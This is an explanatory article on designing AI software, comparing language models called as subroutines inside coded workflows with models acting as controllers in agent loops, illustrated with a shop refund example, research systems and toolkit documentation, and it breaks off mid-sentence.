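# AI Models as Subroutines or as Controllers of Software

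## What it means for software or a model to be in charge

Software that uses artificial intelligence usually combines a large language model with ordinary code. The model is a statistical system that takes in text and produces more text. The ordinary code includes the databases, payment systems and business rules that a company would need anyway. A developer can connect them in two basic ways. Ordinary code can run the whole process and call the model at fixed points, for instance to summarise a letter. Or the model can receive a goal and a set of tools, and its output determines what the code does next. The choice affects how predictable the system is, what it costs to run, how engineers trace its faults and how well the people responsible for it can follow what it did.

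### The parts of a system

A model call is one exchange in which code sends the model some text, called the prompt, and the model returns text. The model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes a probability for every possible option and the software samples one of them, so the same prompt can lead to different replies.

A model that only produces text cannot query a database or pay out money itself, but it can request these actions through tool calls. The developer describes some functions in the prompt, such as one that looks up an order, and the model can reply with a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs. Surrounding code then runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, explains in its software library documentation, *What are agents?*,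 that the request needs an agreed format because an ordinary parser has to extract the function's name and inputs from the model's text.

A model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which explains how the company's programming agent works, defines this limit, the context window, as the maximum number of tokens for one call, counting both prompt and reply. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding code has to resend the relevant history each time. The prompt grows as a task goes on, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window.

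Engineers call the code around a model the harness. It calls the model, carries out the tool calls, manages the prompt and enforces limits. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's Codex as a loop that takes a user's input and uses a model to generate either tool calls or a reply. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a harness that runs separately from the sandbox, a closed-off environment where code executes. In this design, a log of every model call, tool call and result connects the two. Engineers can use such a log, called a trace, to reconstruct a run, which is one execution of the system on one task.

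Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including when it branches, repeats and stops. In ordinary software, a programmer writes all the rules for this in advance, including every branch, though the steps may vary from run to run because the program branches on its data.

### Who chooses the next step

A model works as a controller if it chooses, at run time, which step comes next. If code makes that choice, the model works as a subroutine, which does its piece of work when called and returns the result. A model "chooses" a step only in the sense that its output determines which step runs. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* proposes much the same test, and adds that the presence of a loop doesn't tell the two kinds of system apart, since both can loop. A system can call models in several roles, retry calls and even take a majority vote on an answer, but code is still in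 charge if the developer could have listed every branch and stopping condition beforehand.

The most widely used vocabulary for the distinction comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its December 2024 guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, defines workflows as "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths" and agents as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". An LLM is a large language model, and orchestration here means deciding which model calls and tools run, in what order and with what inputs. A later Anthropic guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the same division.

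The word "agent" needed a definition. In *Building effective agents*, a short commentary on the guide, Willison complained that the word has many possible meanings and that most people who use it assume everyone else means the same thing by it. Vendors have applied it to a single prompt with a single reply. Some of Anthropic's customers used it only for systems that work independently over long periods, while others used it for implementations that follow a set procedure.

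The older programming distinction between a library and a framework helps to show what changes when a model takes over. A library is a collection of routines that a programmer's own code calls when it needs them, for example to sort a list or draw a window. With a framework, the programmer supplies some routines and the framework calls them at the right moment. Johnson and Foote (1988), in *Designing Reusable Classes*, wrote that a framework often "plays the role of the main program", and they called this change an inversion of control. In one of their examples, a user-interface framework runs a start routine, a loop and an end routine, in that order, when the mouse enters a region of the screen. The programmer can change what happens inside each but does not write the sequence. Oregon State University's *An Upside Down Library* describes a library as sitting below the new code and a framework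 as sitting on top of it.

A model used as a subroutine is like a library, and a model used as a controller is like a framework, with the developer's tools as the routines it triggers. The comparison fails in two respects. A programmer can read a framework's sequence of steps in its code before running it, whereas a model generates its sequence afresh in each run. Also, a model never literally calls anything. In both arrangements, the harness calls the model and code queries the database. The two uses of a model must therefore be distinguished by where the choice of the next step comes from, rather than by the direction of the calls, which separates a library from a framework.

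### A refund, handled three ways

Suppose an online shop wants to automate refunds. A customer writes in, and the job has five steps:

1. Read the message and work out which order it concerns and what went wrong.
2. Look up the order.
3. Check the order against the refund policy.
4. Pay the refund, or refuse it.
5. Write to the customer with the outcome.

With the model as subroutine, the developer writes a program that runs these steps in this order for every customer. The program calls the model in step 1, because people describe their problems in too many ways for ordinary code to parse, and again in step 5 to draft the letter. Code alone handles steps 2 to 4. It compares the purchase date with the time limit and the amount with a ceiling, and the result determines whether the money goes out. The model can still cause a wrong payment. If it extracts the wrong order number from the message,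 the program will look up, check and refund the wrong order, even though it runs every step in the right order.

When the model is the controller, the developer doesn't write the sequence of steps. The model receives the customer's message, the refund policy and tools for looking up orders, paying refunds, sending messages and passing a case to a member of staff. It may find two matching orders and send a message asking which one the customer means, a step that isn't in the list above. It may also pay before checking the policy, or stop after the payment without writing to the customer. The developer can prevent some of this behavior by putting checks inside the tools, such as a payment function that rejects any amount above a limit. But the model's output still determines the order of the steps and when the job ends.

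A third possibility is that the model writes a refund program in advance, perhaps after processing the policy and a few hundred old cases, and the program then deals with customers without the model. Code chooses each step at run time, although the model shaped all of them.

### Where the two arrangements came from

Both arrangements took their present form between October 2022 and June 2023. Before that, according to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), systems that acted in an interactive environment typically used a language model to propose actions and a separate controller to choose or execute them. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", let the model choose the actions. At each step, the model uses its context, which contains everything it has observed and done so far, to pick an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarged that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language.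 An action from *L*, called a "thought", doesn't change the environment, but it is added to the context and so affects later choices. The model therefore works in a cycle of thought, action and observation.

For questions about facts, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. Because finishing was one of these actions, the model also decided when to stop, up to a limit of five or seven steps that the researchers set in code. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, against 25.7% for a version that acted without reasoning and 29.4% for one that reasoned without looking anything up. On a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 58.9% and 56.3% for the same two versions. Its large gains came in interactive tasks such as a text-based household game, where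 it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points after seeing only one or two examples itself. Yao and colleagues also recorded a fault specific to this loop, in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

It is less certain why the method works than whether it does. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on the same household game. OpenAI's GPT models did better when the examples did not interleave reasoning with actions, and did as well or better when the guidance was weak or irrelevant. These results undercut the explanation Yao and colleagues gave for their gains, but not the loop itself, which later agents also use.

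*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, March 2023) used the word "controller" for the model itself. In this system, ChatGPT handled requests involving images, speech and video by giving parts of the work to specialised models. It divided each request into tasks, noted which tasks depended on others, and chose a model for each one. But Shen and colleagues fixed much of the process around these choices. Every request went through planning, model selection, execution and a written response, in that order. Code also shortlisted the models for each task, filtering them by type and ranking them by number of downloads.

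Two months later, *Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) gave the opposite approach its name. It proposed embedding a model in an ordinary program, which keeps track of the state of the task and shows the model only what it needs for the current step. The name partly described an existing practice, and the paper listed earlier systems of this kind for summarising and question answering. Its own example answered yes-or-no questions from a large collection of paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. When asked directly whether a paragraph was relevant, the model, OPT-175B, was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers therefore used code to rank the paragraphs by the probability the model assigned to the question when it followed each one. The right paragraph ranked first out of 100 in 79% of cases. The complete program improved on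 ordinary step-by-step prompting by 6.4%. Schlag and colleagues acknowledged that the model has to follow a set procedure, which may limit its flexibility, and that the developer has to understand the task well enough to write that procedure.

In a June blog post, Lilian Weng (2023) described agents that have a language model as their "core controller", supported by planning, memory and tools. The post was inspired by demonstrations such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and it put ReAct and HuggingGPT into one scheme. It also covered LLM+P, a system that leaves the planning to conventional software. The model translates a problem into a formal language, a planning program works out the plan, and the model translates the plan back.

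### Degrees of control

HuggingGPT shows that control comes in degrees. A model may only supply content, or it may pick one of several branches, pick tools and their order, decide when the work is done, or write new code. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) arranges these possibilities on a five-level scale, adapted from Hugging Face's documentation, as part of its case against building systems at the top level. It illustrates each level with a line of code. For example, a router is an "if" statement and a multi-step agent is a "while" loop, both with the model's output as the condition.

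| Level in Mitchell and colleagues | What the model's output determines | What this could mean for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Content only; no effect on program flow | The model drafts the letter to the customer |
| Router | Which of the coded branches runs | The model labels the message as a refund request or a technical question |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model picks card refund or store credit and fills in the amount |
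| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether there is another | The model looks up, checks, pays and writes in an order of its own, then stops |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code exists and runs | The model writes and runs its own script to search for duplicate charges |

An earlier version for general readers, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), describes how the developer and the system share control at each level. At the router level, the developer controls everything the system can do, and the system controls when it does each thing. A multi-step agent controls which functions to use, when and how, although the developer still decides which functions exist. Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level as systems that write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

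The scale is more useful as a list of things a model can control than as a single measure. Its makers describe moving up it as requiring both less input from the user and less code from the developer, but either can happen without the other. *What are agents?* gives a single tool call and a multi-step agent the same rank, while Mitchell and colleagues put them on different levels. The separation is right for control flow, because only the multi-step agent decides whether to continue.

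The top level is harder to place. A model that writes a piece of code, receives the result, and writes another piece in response is choosing each step at run time and expressing it as code. If the model instead writes a whole program that runs to the end without it, the steps follow a script that the model wrote. *Workflow vs. Agent* makes the same distinction. It describes a plan that the system executes without deviation as a workflow written by an AI, which becomes agentic once execution can revise the plan. The scale does not separate who wrote the steps from who selects them at run time.

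Who controls the steps is also a separate question from how closely people supervise the system. A model might choose every step of a refund while an employee approves each one, and a fixed program might issue refunds all night with nobody watching. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* presents another five-level scale, based on the user's role while the agent works.

### Three borderline systems

Anthropic classes routing as a workflow, although the run-time test might suggest otherwise because the model chooses what happens next at one point. In its customer-service example, a model sorts general questions, refund requests and technical problems into different processes. The classification is sound because the developer has fixed when the model chooses, what its options are and what follows each one. The model may mislabel a refund request and send it to technical support, but it cannot create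 a path that the developer didn't write.

A router nevertheless needs only a few changes to become a controller. A developer who runs the router in a loop, feeds each result back to the model, and adds a "stop" branch has built an agent. These changes greatly increase the number of possible paths. One choice among five branches gives five paths, which a developer can test in full, while ten successive choices among five tools give nearly ten million sequences.

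The loop of such an agent is code, often only a few lines, and it may contain firm rules, such as a maximum number of steps or an instruction to stop when the same tool has failed three times. Within the limits that this code enforces, the model is still the controller, because the loop only specifies that there will be a next step. No one can tell from reading the loop whether that step will be a payment or a database query. The harness ends the run when it reaches a limit, but the model can end it earlier.

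Anthropic's guide classifies a pattern called orchestrator-workers as a workflow, although the model has some of the control. In this pattern, a central model breaks a task into parts, delegates them to other model calls and combines the results. The developer fixes that outline, but the model decides what the parts are at run time, based on the input. By the run-time test, the pattern is therefore a mixture, much like HuggingGPT.

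The remaining case is a coded workflow with an agent inside it. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes a refund program in which a script pays simple claims and an agent takes over the conversation when a claim is complicated. The documentation for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building such systems, says that most production systems combine workflows and agents, though it gives no count. It advises developers to decide, for each step, whether the model, code or a person should determine the outcome. The run-time test can also be applied one level at a time. Code is in control between the steps of the refund program, and the model is in control within the step that handles complicated claims. Calling the whole system a workflow would be accurate about its overall structure but misleading about that step, where the model might be able to pay out money through a sequence of actions that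 nobody coded.

The nesting also works in reverse. Microsoft's toolkit can wrap a workflow so that an agent calls it as a single tool. A shop could package steps 2 to 4 of the refund this way. The agent would decide whether and when to start a refund, but it could not pay one without the policy check, because the check and the payment would be in the same piece of code.

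## How a model works as a subroutine

When a program calls a model as a subroutine, it needs a reply that ordinary code can use. A person would understand the reply "It sounds as if the kettle she bought in March has stopped working", but a function that looks up orders needs an order number. Much of the work therefore goes into the code before and after the call.

### One embedded call

For example, the first step of the refund program has to work out what a customer is writing about. The code takes the message and the customer's recent orders from the database and inserts them into a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps. The template contains instructions to identify which order the message concerns and what went wrong. The model receives only the completed prompt, so if the code fetches just the last ten orders and the customer means an older one, the model cannot identify it.

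The code then sends the prompt to the model, usually with a schema that lists the fields the reply must contain and the type of value each can hold. Here the schema might require an order number and a problem, with the problem limited to "damaged", "late", "wrong item" or "unclear".

Asking for this format in the prompt usually works, but not always. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes a stricter method, constrained decoding, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use in their services. The provider turns the schema into a grammar that determines, at each point in the reply, which tokens could still lead to a valid result. The software excludes all other tokens before it samples the next one. When the reply reaches the problem field, only tokens that begin one of the four permitted values remain. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the errors this prevents, including invalid syntax, missing fields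 and inconsistent data types.

Imposing a schema on a model's reply does not remove wrong answers. An order number can have the right format and belong to the wrong order. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of tool calls, a schema changed the accuracy of Llama and Mistral models by 0.0 percentage points, as they already produced valid formats every time. Accuracy can even fall when a schema is large or deeply nested, according to *ExtractBench*. An unconstrained reply can leave out one difficult field and still get the rest right, while a constrained reply has to follow the whole structure. It therefore helps to include a value such as "unclear" in the schema, so that a valid reply doesn't have to contain a guess.

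The code then checks that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer and that the shop has delivered it. It can't check whether the customer meant this order or another one from the same week.

If the call or the validation fails, the code can try again. For temporary faults such as a lost connection, it makes sense to wait longer before each retry. *ADK for Go 2.0* (Klopfenstein and Maddula, 2026) describes the default policy in one of Google's toolkits, which is five attempts with a delay that starts at one second and doubles after each failure. The toolkit also randomises the four delays, so their total varies but is at most 15 seconds. For an invalid answer, the code can add the validation error to the prompt and call the model again. Neither kind of retry helps if the customer never gave enough information to identify the order.

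If the last attempt fails, the code needs a fallback. It could try a larger model, send the customer a form that asks for the order number, or pass the case to a member of staff. In Google's toolkit, a program can stop at a question such as "Approve a $200 refund? (yes/no)" without calling a model, save its state and resume when the answer arrives, even if the software has restarted. But a person's answer can also be in the wrong format, and Google's *Human input for agent workflows* warns that a schema will not convert it. The developer has to provide a form with suitable fields or add another model call to convert the answer.

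A program can call a model through an ordinary function. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the developer writes only the function's name, its typed inputs and outputs, and a description of the task. When the program calls the function, the software builds the prompt from these, calls the model and converts the reply into the declared type. The rest of the program uses the result like that of any other function.

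### Four ways to combine calls

Many tasks need more than one model call. Anthropic's guide describes four patterns in which code determines how the calls are combined, and a fifth, orchestrator-workers, in which a model has some control over how the work is divided.

**Chaining** passes the output of one call to the next. A program might request an outline of a document, check that the outline meets certain criteria, and only then request the document itself. The check between the calls, which the guide calls a gate, can be ordinary code. Each call has an easier task than producing the whole document at once, but the user waits longer.

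**Routing**, the pattern used to sort customer messages in the previous section, can also save money. A program can send common questions to a small, cheap model and unusual ones to a larger model.

**Parallel calls** run at the same time, and code combines their results. They can handle different parts of a task, or all attempt the same task and vote. In the guide's example of voting, several prompts review a program for security flaws. The developer has to decide how many votes are enough to flag it. Suppose three reviews err independently, and each finds a real flaw 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound programs. If one vote is enough, the system catches 99% of flaws but flags 27% of sound programs. If two are required, it catches 90% of flaws and flags 3% of sound programs. Several calls to the same model are likely to share some errors, so the real gain from voting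 will usually be smaller.

**Evaluate-and-revise**, which Anthropic calls evaluator-optimizer, alternates between two model calls. For example, one call translates a literary passage, another criticises the translation, and the first then revises it. The model partly controls when the loop ends, because the evaluator's verdict determines whether there is another round, but code decides what happens in each round and sets the maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends setting that maximum and a quality threshold in advance, because an evaluator can keep finding minor faults long after the text has stopped improving.

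The same guide advises developers to try a single model call first and to split the task only if the result isn't good enough. If an ordinary tool can evaluate the output, such as a program that checks code style, the guide recommends using it instead of a model.

### Google's refund workflow

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a toolkit for building systems with models. Google released version 2.0 for Python in May 2026 and introduced it with an example about refunds. The developer describes a process as a graph. Its nodes are steps, which may be functions, model calls or requests to a person, and its edges specify which step may follow which.

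| Step in Google's example | What does the work | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the purchase history | Code | The eligibility decision |
| Decide whether the customer is eligible | Model, with a tool for looking up the policy | The routing function |
| Read the decision and set the route | Code | The refund if true, closing the ticket if false |
| Issue the refund | Code | The email |
| Draft and send the email | Model, with a tool for sending email | Closing the ticket |
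| Close the ticket | Code | Nothing |

The program can't pay the refund before the model has given a decision, because no edge leads directly from the purchase history to the refund. But the model makes that decision, whereas the refund program in the previous section compared dates and amounts in code. The graph also doesn't guarantee that the model looks up the policy. Despite its instructions, the model could reply without using the policy tool, and the program would carry on. It could also skip sending the email. The model therefore has a little control within each of these two steps, but code fixes the order of the steps.

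Google compared this workflow with an agent that had the same five tools and a prompt listing the steps in order. The agent used 5,152 tokens and took 7.2 seconds per run, while the workflow used 2,265 tokens and took 5.7 seconds. One would expect a saving like this because the agent has to process its accumulated context again each time it picks a tool, even when only one next step makes sense. However, Google calls the figures illustrative and says they come from mock services, which return prepared answers instead of using a real database or payment system. Google also gives no figures on whether either version made the right refund decisions.

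The weakest point in the example is the code that reads the model's decision. The prompt tells the model to output exactly "true" or "false", but the routing function only checks whether the letters "true" appear anywhere in the reply, ignoring case. Replies such as "not true" or "It is true that the customer complained, but the time limit has passed" would therefore count as approval and trigger a refund. Conversely, a reply such as "I cannot find the policy" doesn't contain those letters, so the program would close the ticket as if the model had refused the refund.

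A typed interface avoids this by making the model return a value of a declared type, which the code reads directly. Later in the same post, Google describes the eligibility step as returning a structured reply with an "is_eligible" field and a separate reason, but the code it shows doesn't use structured replies, although the toolkit supports them. Google's *Data handling for agent workflows* explains how to attach an output schema to a model step, and its *Build graph routes for agent workflows* says a route can depend on a true-or-false value rather than text. A graph can also have a default route for any value that no other edge matches.

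For refunds, a field with the values "eligible", "not eligible" and "undecided" would be better still. The code could send undecided requests, and any that take the default route, to a member of staff. The words in the model's explanation could then no longer trigger a payment. A wrong value in the field still could, so the code should also check the purchase date and the amount before it pays.

### What each call can see

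Google's example keeps prompts short partly by giving each step only the data it needs. In longer programs, calls depend on earlier results, so the developer needs a rule for what to pass on. Qi and colleagues base their rule on how ordinary programs manage memory. When one function calls another, the computer keeps the caller's variables while the inner function runs, then discards the inner function's variables and returns only its result to the caller.

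In their example, A and B are functions, and C and D are model calls. A calls B, and C then runs within B.

1. While C runs, its context contains A, B and C in full, because A and B are its ancestors in the tree of calls.
2. When C finishes, the program removes C's prompt and intermediate work from the context and keeps a one-line summary of the result in B.
3. When D runs next, its context contains A and B in full and the summary of C, but nothing else from C.

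In the refund example, A could be the whole case and B the investigation of a complaint. C might read a long email exchange and return "item arrived broken, customer sent photos". D, which assesses the claim, would receive only that line.

The usual alternative is a flat log, in which each call receives everything that came before. If each of 50 steps adds 500 tokens, the last call processes 24,500 tokens of history, and all 50 calls together process about 610,000. According to Qi and colleagues, context length in the call tree depends on the depth of the current call, not on the number of steps so far.

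This is only approximately true, because the summaries also take up space. If one function makes 50 calls in a row and keeps a 20-token summary of each, the last call receives 980 tokens of summaries. In a wide, shallow tree like this, the context grows with the number of steps, though 25 times more slowly than in the flat log. To keep it within a fixed limit, the program would also have to merge or drop old summaries.

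The summaries can also leave out something important. If the emails mentioned a second broken item and C's summary did not, D would assess the claim without that information. The program keeps the full record, which helps engineers investigate the mistake later, but D has no access to it. The developer can reduce the risk by having C return specific fields, such as a list of every item concerned, in addition to a line of free text.

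Qi and colleagues consider it a category error to let a model run loops and branches, but their own design gives the model some influence over what runs next. A function can use the model's choice of next stage to select the matching branch, or run an exploratory loop in which the model picks each step, up to a limit set in code. The tree is therefore built during the run, whereas the developer of Google's refund graph draws all the edges beforehand.

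### Checks that the model cannot skip

The call tree limits what the model receives, while two related designs focus on the conditions that must hold before the process can continue. In one, *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes the procedure as a program called a blueprint. The program calls the model for limited tasks, such as interpreting an error log, but the model never decides which step runs next. A step can have a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which its result must satisfy before the program moves on.

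One blueprint, in use at a company with tens of thousands of servers, diagnoses programs that have run out of memory. It calls the model twice, to explain the cause and to suggest a remedy. After the alert and before these calls, the blueprint has to copy the server's memory to a file, which briefly freezes the server. A precondition blocks the copying until the server has stopped receiving customer traffic. Before the team added this check, about six diagnoses per quarter copied the memory of a server still in use, and afterwards none did. A second blueprint, for crashes in a mobile app, has a postcondition that blocks the draft report if the blueprint can't find a code change that might have caused the crash. Without this postcondition, the model would invent a plausible cause.

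Qiu and colleagues also tested the approach on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,000 requests for travel plans. A plan has to meet the traveller's stated requirements, such as a budget, and unstated commonsense ones, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. Their system met all of them in 35.56% of cases. ATLAS, a system of several specialised agents, did so in 18.00% with the same model, and the ReAct loop in 10.40%. The advantage came from the commonsense rules, many of which the blueprint enforced in code. For example, the program kept a list of restaurants already in the plan and removed them from the options. On the stated requirements alone, 38.89% of the blueprint's plans met all of them, slightly fewer than the 42.00% for ATLAS.

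The blueprint's author had written rules that the other systems might have lacked. To test whether this explained the result, Qiu and colleagues added the same rules to the other systems' prompts and reran 100 of the tasks. The blueprint scored 37.2 and ATLAS 24.5, which suggests that enforcing a rule in code helps more than stating it in a prompt.

The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. This score is supposed to be the average of two pass rates, but the blueprint's two rates in the main results average about 71%. The paper also reports only 11 breaches of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, even though about 46% of the plans failed at least one such rule.

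*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes putting the main check at the end of a longer stretch of work, called a deterministic envelope. The envelope may include many model and tool calls, and its steps can vary from run to run. The result remains a draft until it passes the exit check, and only a result that passes can change the official state of the process, such as the approved version of a program. A model can therefore control the steps inside the envelope, while code or a person controls what comes out.

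Before the run, the developer specifies which properties of a result matter to the rest of the process, and a set of conditions *C*. Mandl and colleagues write the relevant properties of a result *y* as π(*y*). The check accepts *y* if and only if π(*y*) satisfies *C*. Two results with the same relevant properties count as equivalent, even if they differ in other ways.

One example is a programming agent that has to make a payment system reject invalid international bank account numbers (IBANs). Seven conditions apply. For example, the system must reject invalid numbers with a particular error code, all existing tests must still pass, and the agent may not add unapproved software libraries or alter the acceptance tests. In the first of three imagined runs, the agent meets all the conditions and the change becomes official. In the second, the code works but uses an unapproved library, so a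 check rejects it. In the third, the agent writes code quite different from the first run's, but it meets all the conditions and the check accepts it.

The exit check guarantees only the properties that someone thought to include. In the example, if no condition covers account numbers in lower case, one accepted version might allow them and another might reject them.

Where the check belongs depends on what the result can affect. Changes to a private copy of a program can wait for a check at the end, but a payment needs one before the money leaves. Mandl and colleagues combine this with how easy the result is to check:

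| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Let the work vary widely and accept results automatically | Accept results, then review them later or check a sample |
| **Irreversible** | Allow little variation and check strictly before the effect | Have a person approve, or don't use a model at run time |

Mandl and colleagues also recommend letting the agent stop and ask for a review when a requirement is ambiguous or the agent lacks evidence, since forcing it to produce a result encourages guessing. These are design proposals, and the team has not yet tested whether envelopes make real processes more stable or easier to trace.

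### Foreseeing the branches

In all these designs, the developer has to know the procedure well enough to write it, a limit that Schlag and colleagues acknowledged in their own design. Developers can easily leave out a path. Google's refund graph, for example, emails the customer only after a refund. If the claim is refused, the graph closes the ticket without telling the customer. An agent with the same tools might have emailed the customer anyway, although its prompt didn't include instructions for what to do after a refusal either.

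Writing the code may not take long. The blueprints Qiu and colleagues describe include one of 87 lines for leave requests, one of 290 for app crashes and one of 332 for memory failures. People at the company wrote 53 workflows with a model's help, and more than 90% of these passed a basic test within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the others failed because the business rules contradicted each other, and the owner of the rules had to resolve the contradictions before anyone could code them. An agent could have started work with the contradictory rules, but its output would then have determined which rule prevailed in each case.

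Developers have more work to do as the number of exceptions grows. Google acknowledges that fixed graphs become cumbersome when a process has to repeat steps, collect more information or branch into complicated subtasks. Its toolkit also lets developers write the control flow as ordinary Python code, with loops and conditions. This makes complicated paths easier to express, but the developer still has to anticipate them.

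For some tasks, nobody can write the full procedure in advance. Qiu and colleagues tested their method on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. It solved 56.7% of 30 tasks, while ReAct solved 43.3%. Both methods failed on several kinds of task, including some on plant growth and genetics, where the system has to discover something that a fixed procedure can't anticipate. Qi and colleagues limit their argument to work with a known structure and accept that an agent may be better for open-ended research.

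A default branch that sends cases to staff can catch many that the developer didn't foresee, but only if the program detects that they are unusual. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on one order and an exchange on another, but the schema has room for only one order and one problem. The model can return a valid reply about the refund, and the program can then confirm that the order exists, pay the refund correctly and close the ticket without anyone handling the exchange.

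## How a model works as a controller

When a model works as a controller, the developer doesn't write branches for cases such as the customer who wants a refund on one order and an exchange on another. The code is mainly a loop that calls the model, runs whatever tool it requests and calls it again. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* reduces this to six lines of code. A slightly longer version, with a permission check and a step limit, looks like this:

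```
context = goal + rules + tool descriptions + customer's message

repeat up to 20 times:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    if the tool call is permitted:
        result = run(tool call)
    else:
        result = "permission denied"
    context = context + reply + result

pass the case to a member of staff
```

The first line builds the prompt. In OpenAI's Codex, the prompt includes a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it takes. It also covers which folders the agent may change and when it should ask the user for permission. The user's request comes last.

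If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the request and the result to the context. If the reply contains only text, the loop ends, even if the job isn't finished. In Codex, the last message may be a question for the user, and a model that gives up halfway also ends the loop with a text-only reply.

### One refund through the loop

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle from order 4630 leaks and asks for her money back. The prompt contains the shop's refund policy, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. The model has tools for looking up orders, paying refunds, sending messages and consulting staff. One run might go as follows:

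| Model call | What the model requests | What the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 4630 | One kettle, delivered 9 days ago, price $0, "replacement for order 4417" |
| 2 | Look up order 4417 | One kettle, delivered 10 weeks ago, price $35 |
| 3 | Ask staff which delivery date counts | "The replacement's" |
| 4 | Pay $35 on order 4417 | Payment confirmed |
| 5 | Write to the customer | Message sent |
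| 6 | Nothing; the reply is a short report | The loop ends |

No developer wrote a branch for refunds on free replacements. The fixed refund program described earlier compares a date with a time limit and an amount with a ceiling. Both would have passed, and the program would have paid the customer $0 and sent a confirmation. In the agent's run, the note about order 4417 entered the context after the first call, and the model based its next request on that note.

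The same loop can produce worse runs. After the second call, the model could have requested the $35 payment without asking anyone, or refused the refund because the first kettle arrived ten weeks ago. The policy doesn't cover replacements, so either decision would look reasonable, and the model might decide differently for two customers with the same problem.

### What code still decides

The developer doesn't choose the steps but can still set limits in code:

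- The developer decides which tools exist. If the shop leaves out a tool for changing prices, no reply from the model can change a price.
- The harness checks whether each call may run.
- The harness can pause until a person approves a call.
- The harness can limit the number of steps, the time or the money a run uses.
- The harness determines what stays in the context, for example by removing old tool results.

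Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings for tools that run on the company's servers. A call can run automatically, wait for a person's approval or go through an evaluation, in which the server allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. After a denial, the model receives an error as the result of its call and may then make a different one. A developer who blocks card refunds therefore also has to consider whether the agent can issue store credit.

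The evaluation takes into account what the user has asked for. If the shop passes on a customer's text as a user message, the server treats that text as the user's intention and may allow a call it would otherwise deny. Anthropic therefore recommends requiring approval for any tool that a customer shouldn't be able to run without review.

These settings don't cover tools that run in the developer's own software, as the shop's payment function probably would, so the shop has to put its checks in that function. Codex has a similar gap. Its sandbox covers only its own tool for running commands, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Where a rule does apply, it can be strict. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, for example, a rule that denies a tool blocks it even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

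### Descriptions that do the work of code

In Google's refund graph, the program couldn't pay before the model had decided on eligibility, because no edge bypassed that decision. In an agent, the same rule might be a sentence in the payment tool's description: "Use only after checking the order against the policy." The model usually follows it, but the harness doesn't enforce it. Developers therefore have to write tool descriptions as carefully as code and design tools that are hard to misuse.

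Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. Some of the agent's tools accepted relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder. Once the agent had moved to another folder, the same path pointed to a different place, and the model made mistakes. Anthropic changed the tools to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, and the model then used them without mistakes. In a conventional program, the calling code would have kept track of the folder. The agent had no such code, so the fix had to go into the tools. The team spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt.

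The wording of a tool's description can also have a large effect. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an agent tried out a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrote the description to prevent the errors it had run into. Later agents using the new description completed their tasks in 40% less time. The system's prompt also has rules about how much work to do, which Anthropic added after early versions created 50 agents for simple questions. A simple factual question should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison 2 to 4 agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than 10 agents. A programmer would normally write these rules as "if" statements.

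The Quarkus project, which makes a toolkit for Java programs, published an example service that passes questions to a medical, legal or technical expert, each of which is a model call. The workflow version used routing. In the agent version, a model had the three experts as tools, so the developer wrote no routing code, and the agent could consult two experts about one question. The prompt told the model to return the expert's answer unchanged, but the model appeared to reprocess it anyway, which made the service considerably slower. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and a current one might well follow the instruction, but ordinary code would return the answer unchanged whichever model the service used.

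Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* advises against dealing with such failures by adding more and more conditions to the prompt, because the result is fragile and hard to maintain. It recommends clear general guidance with a few varied examples. A long list of conditions also has the main drawback of a fixed procedure, since someone has to foresee each case, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

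### Why the context grows

The call tree described in the previous section drops finished work from the context, but a plain agent loop keeps all of it, like the flat log. Suppose the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each step adds another 1,000. The first call processes 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the fiftieth 50,000. The total for 50 calls is:

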